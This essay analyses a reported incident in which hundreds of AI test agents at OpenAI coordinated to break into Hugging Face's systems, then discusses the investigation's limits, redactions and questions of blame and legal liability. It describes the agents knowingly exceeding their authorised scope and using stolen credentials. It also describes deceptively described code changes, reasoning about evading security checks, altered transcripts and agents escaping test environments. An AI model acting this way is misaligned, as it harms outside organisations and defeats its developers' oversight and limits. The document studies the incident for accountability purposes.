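Many agents also seemed to act against their own interests to help others. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tests, so that the rest could learn from the results. This is evidence against the idea that each agent cared only about passing its own test. However, several volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one set of risky experiments prepared to run one itself, but abandoned it minutes before submitting its work because it judged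 the risk to its own task too high. Its willingness to help seems to have had a limit, though one case doesn't show what the limit was for the others.

### Whether the agents knew it was out of bounds

There is fairly strong evidence that the agents knew their users would object to the attack on Hugging Face, rather than attacking it by mistake. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that the activity was not part of what they had been asked to do. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server, not Hugging Face. Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

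The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for remarks showing that an agent thought the attack was an intended part of the task, and they found none. The true share of agents that thought so could still be as high as 26% if they checked ten transcripts, or about 10% if they checked thirty. So some agents may have misunderstood the task, but that is very unlikely to explain why most of them took part.

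A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of what it called huge ethical risks, but it kept using the stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The agent that vetoed the email used the same name as the one that had found working credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers. If it was the same agent, it objected to deceiving a person directly but still broke into a server.

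Concerns of this kind rarely changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting the problem was not their task. Others noted they had no obvious way to report it, but did not look for one.

It is harder to establish what the agents knew in a group of incidents at Anthropic. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model that believed it was in a simulation may not have known that it was harming anyone. To judge it, we would want to know whether it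 would have stopped if it had been told that the systems were real. OpenAI's agents do not have this excuse for ignoring the limits of their task, since those limits applied whether or not the agents were in a test.

### What brought the attack about

Even a complete account of the agents' motives would explain only part of what happened. OpenAI asked the investigators to consider whether ExploitGym had contributed, and they thought it had. Impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Many tasks also gave agents a reason to look for different versions of a program, which took them to the package system where they could find each other. Some agents had large enough budgets to run for days, so they could organise long projects.

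One agent stayed out and the attack went on, as it probably would have if almost any other agent had done the same. So if we ask only whether Hugging Face would have been safe without a particular agent, we may have to say, as with the two assassins, that nearly all 700 made no difference, although together they carried out the attack. The attack depended much more clearly on things OpenAI controlled, such as whether agents could reach a shared system.

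The 700 attackers are also not 700 separate pieces of evidence about how the research model tends to behave. Most were copies of one model, which made them somewhat like reruns, but they didn't all start from the same point, and they read one another's messages. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack, many of them soon after another agent posted a breakthrough. This is good evidence about how the model behaves when hundreds of its peers are already cheating, but much weaker evidence about what a single copy would do by itself.

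### What the investigators could not test

Investigators could have answered several of these questions by rerunning the agents under different conditions. They could have told an agent that nobody would read its transcript, given it a task it could solve, or run it alone without a message board, and then checked whether it still looked for a way into Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

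The investigators also relied heavily on AI systems to read the evidence, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and nobody could have read them all in six days. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and produced well over a thousand pages of it. They made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

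GPT-5.6 Sol was itself the model behind about 5% of the agents involved, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of this. They report that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but only rarely about hiding from humans, and a reader sympathetic to the agents could easily have missed cases of hiding from humans. The finding that agents knew they were out of bounds is more reliable, because such a reader would have been more likely to understate it than exaggerate it. Some of the records were also unreliable because agents had altered entries in at least 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

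The scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts contain only hints. The agent that refused to delete Hugging Face's machines may have been unwilling to cause that kind of damage, or it may have seen that deleting them would not help it. To tell which, someone would have to put the agent in a situation where deleting a machine was the only way to succeed.

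METR had asked for much more than this before the investigation. In a post summarised by The Decoder, it set out what outsiders would need to find out both what had happened in such an incident and how the model's training had led to the behaviour.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What the investigators of the attack had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model |
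| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of the board's activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

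METR also thought an investigation should examine whether agents would have been willing to behave worse in different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. It accepted that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The investigation of the attack is best understood as a narrower inquiry, because it established much about what the agents did and wrote but included almost no tests of how they would have behaved in different circumstances.

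### OpenAI's right to redact

The terms of the investigation also caused a dispute. Wijk and colleagues were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report contained more than a hundred passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish thirty word for word, and they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

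Critics argued that nobody should call an investigation independent if the company under investigation can edit the result. They added that the investigators would need OpenAI's goodwill to get access next time. The investigators took no payment, although they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stood by their conclusions and said OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to them.

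That statement is useful because it lets readers estimate how much is missing, even though they can't see what it is. The amount can vary widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their text but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers who know only what a company was allowed to remove can therefore infer little about how much it did remove.

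The scope of the investigation may have mattered more than the redactions. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Investigators have seen the material that is redacted and can tell readers that it was important, but they never collect evidence on questions outside the scope, so nobody knows whether it would have changed their conclusions.

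Anthropic has published more of its work on its own incidents. It first found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering material to share with METR, it discovered relevant transcripts that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The size of that search is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, which raises the same worry about a model judging models like itself.

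Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. This case at least has a rate, about 21%, and an independent report came out at the same time. METR is also investigating the hacking incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this investigation is separate from METR's November report on research. News searches found no results from the investigation.

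### Could the system itself be answerable?

Even if a full investigation had shown exactly why the agents attacked Hugging Face, it might still be a mistake to blame them. We can explain why a dog bit someone without thinking the dog owes anyone an apology. Being answerable here means being a proper target for demands such as "How could you do that?"

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a behavioural test for normative commitment, while Keshet denies that language models are responsible agents. Being committed to a norm means treating it as binding, which takes more than acting in line with it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees but isn't committed to doing so. In people, we look for signs of commitment such as keeping to a rule when it is against their interests, objecting when others break it, and putting things right after breaking it themselves.

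The agents showed several of these signs, but mostly towards the rules of their own message board. They developed conventions for vetoing an action or asking others to hold off from it. Agents that set off false alarms apologised to the board. One that had promised to run a risky experiment tried to delay it, came under pressure from another agent, and decided to keep its promise because of "continuity and fairness". Meanwhile, the agents knowingly broke OpenAI's instructions. Someone judging by behaviour alone might conclude that they were committed to one another's rules but not to their developer's.

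That conclusion would be premature, because conformity has other explanations. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, in which people who make mistakes usually apologise. The agents had also learned to collaborate during training. And they did not always respect the board's conventions. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody replied. To tell commitment from imitation, a behavioural test would have to compare many similar scenarios. It could check whether an agent would keep a promise to the board if no other agent could find out that it had broken it, and whether it would defend a rule that it had no reason to think useful. This would require controlled reruns, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

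It is less clear what evidence could count against a denial like Keshet's, because that depends on what language models are supposed to lack. If the claim is that they can't respond to moral reasons, their behaviour is relevant. The agent that stayed out of the attack because the attack was malicious is some evidence that they can, and on Fischer and Ravizza's view, even one such response could be strong evidence. But if responsibility requires the ability to feel guilt, more such behaviour would hardly help, since a model can write a convincing apology whether or not it feels anything. We would need a theory of which systems have feelings, and evidence about how the model works inside.

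A third possibility is that an answerable agent must last long enough to change in response to criticism. How developers run the system matters more here than anything the agent writes. Once an agent's run ends, nothing people say can change it. The developer can retrain the underlying model, but the retrained model may have no record of the attack.

It is also unclear what would be answerable. It might be each of the 700 agents, each of the two models, or the board as a whole, which no longer exists. We don't have this difficulty with the bookkeeper, because the same person wrote the invoice and hears the complaint. Someone persuaded by the behavioural evidence would still have to say whether it is evidence about the agents, the models or the board.

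### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that even if a system is not answerable for what it did, it is sometimes unfair to blame the people who built or used it. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act in ways that its makers did not program and could not have foreseen. Then nobody has the control and awareness that blame usually requires, and the machine is not a suitable target either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

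The argument is strongest when the behaviour is new. No engineer at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and probably none imagined agents recruiting each other on a message board to do it. But people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict exactly how it will turn out. Just as the bookkeeper may be to blame for drinking before she signs the accounts, a developer may be to blame for running a system it knows it can't fully predict or control.

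How far this closes the gap depends on what people knew when they decided to run the system. In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a review of 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some of the agents had escaped from their test environments, and OpenAI was among the companies that contributed models and information. After that, a large developer would find it hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to break out of a test. It could still say that it had not expected agents to cooperate on this scale.

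A gap may also remain because many people each made a small contribution. Someone designed a test with impossible tasks, someone else let agents share a package system, and others decided how long the agents could run. Each person's decision may have been reasonable given what they knew. If so, the firm may have been careless even though no single employee was, and it may not be fair to resent anyone the way we might resent the bookkeeper's manager.

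### Liability for a foreseeable risk

Courts can often order a firm to pay for harm without finding anyone to blame in this way. A negligence claim depends mainly on whether the firm failed to take reasonable care to prevent a foreseeable kind of harm, and whether that failure caused the damage. Similarly, a keeper who leaves a tiger's cage open may have to compensate a person the tiger mauls, and the court doesn't need to decide why the tiger attacked.

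In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care as a formula. A precaution is reasonable if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that isolating a group of test agents properly would cost $50,000 and would remove a 2% chance of a break-in that causes $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $200,000, so a firm that saves the $50,000 has been careless. These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the agents' motives do not appear in the formula. They matter only if they affect how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or which precautions would work.

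For assigning responsibility, what happened in the days before the attack matters more than the agents' chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues report that on 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the package system. On 4 July, heavy use by agents caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some of its tests to investigate. It replaced the system with a fresh copy on 6 July and restarted the tests the next day. By the late afternoon of 8 July, agents were again using the system to leave each other messages. OpenAI has since said that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

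This does not prove negligence. A court would have to establish what OpenAI's staff had noticed by 7 July, whether the repairs they made then were reasonable, and whether better precautions would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity requests because they would have interfered with the test. The investigators thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the quality of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their scope. Their work is therefore much more informative about the agents' reasoning than about whether OpenAI was negligent.

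Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. This division seems sensible, because a firm that could escape liability by showing that its agent had acted on its own initiative would have less reason to control agents that are likely to do so.

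A court might find that OpenAI should compensate Hugging Face for the attack because OpenAI had left a known weakness open, without ever learning whether the research model would have done something worse. OpenAI still needs to know that before it trains the next model, since closing one route to Hugging Face may not change a model's tendency to look for others.

### How people divide blame between humans and machines

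Jurors and the public may not divide blame as a careful investigator would. For *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had people read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. A human and a machine shared control of each car, one driving and the other able to step in. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

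The participants were assigning blame, which is not the same as judging what caused the death. Someone may think the car's software contributed as much as the driver, but find it odd to blame software. In practice people can confuse the two judgements, and Awad and colleagues worried that juries would be too lenient about faults in automated cars. If a jury blames the driver for an accident that better software would also have prevented, the manufacturer has less reason to improve the software.

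This pattern would have a different effect in the Hugging Face case. The driver of an automated car is usually a customer, so blame that moves from the machine to the human also moves away from the manufacturer. OpenAI had both built the agents and decided how to test them, so observers who found it odd to blame the agents and looked for a human instead would mostly find OpenAI employees.
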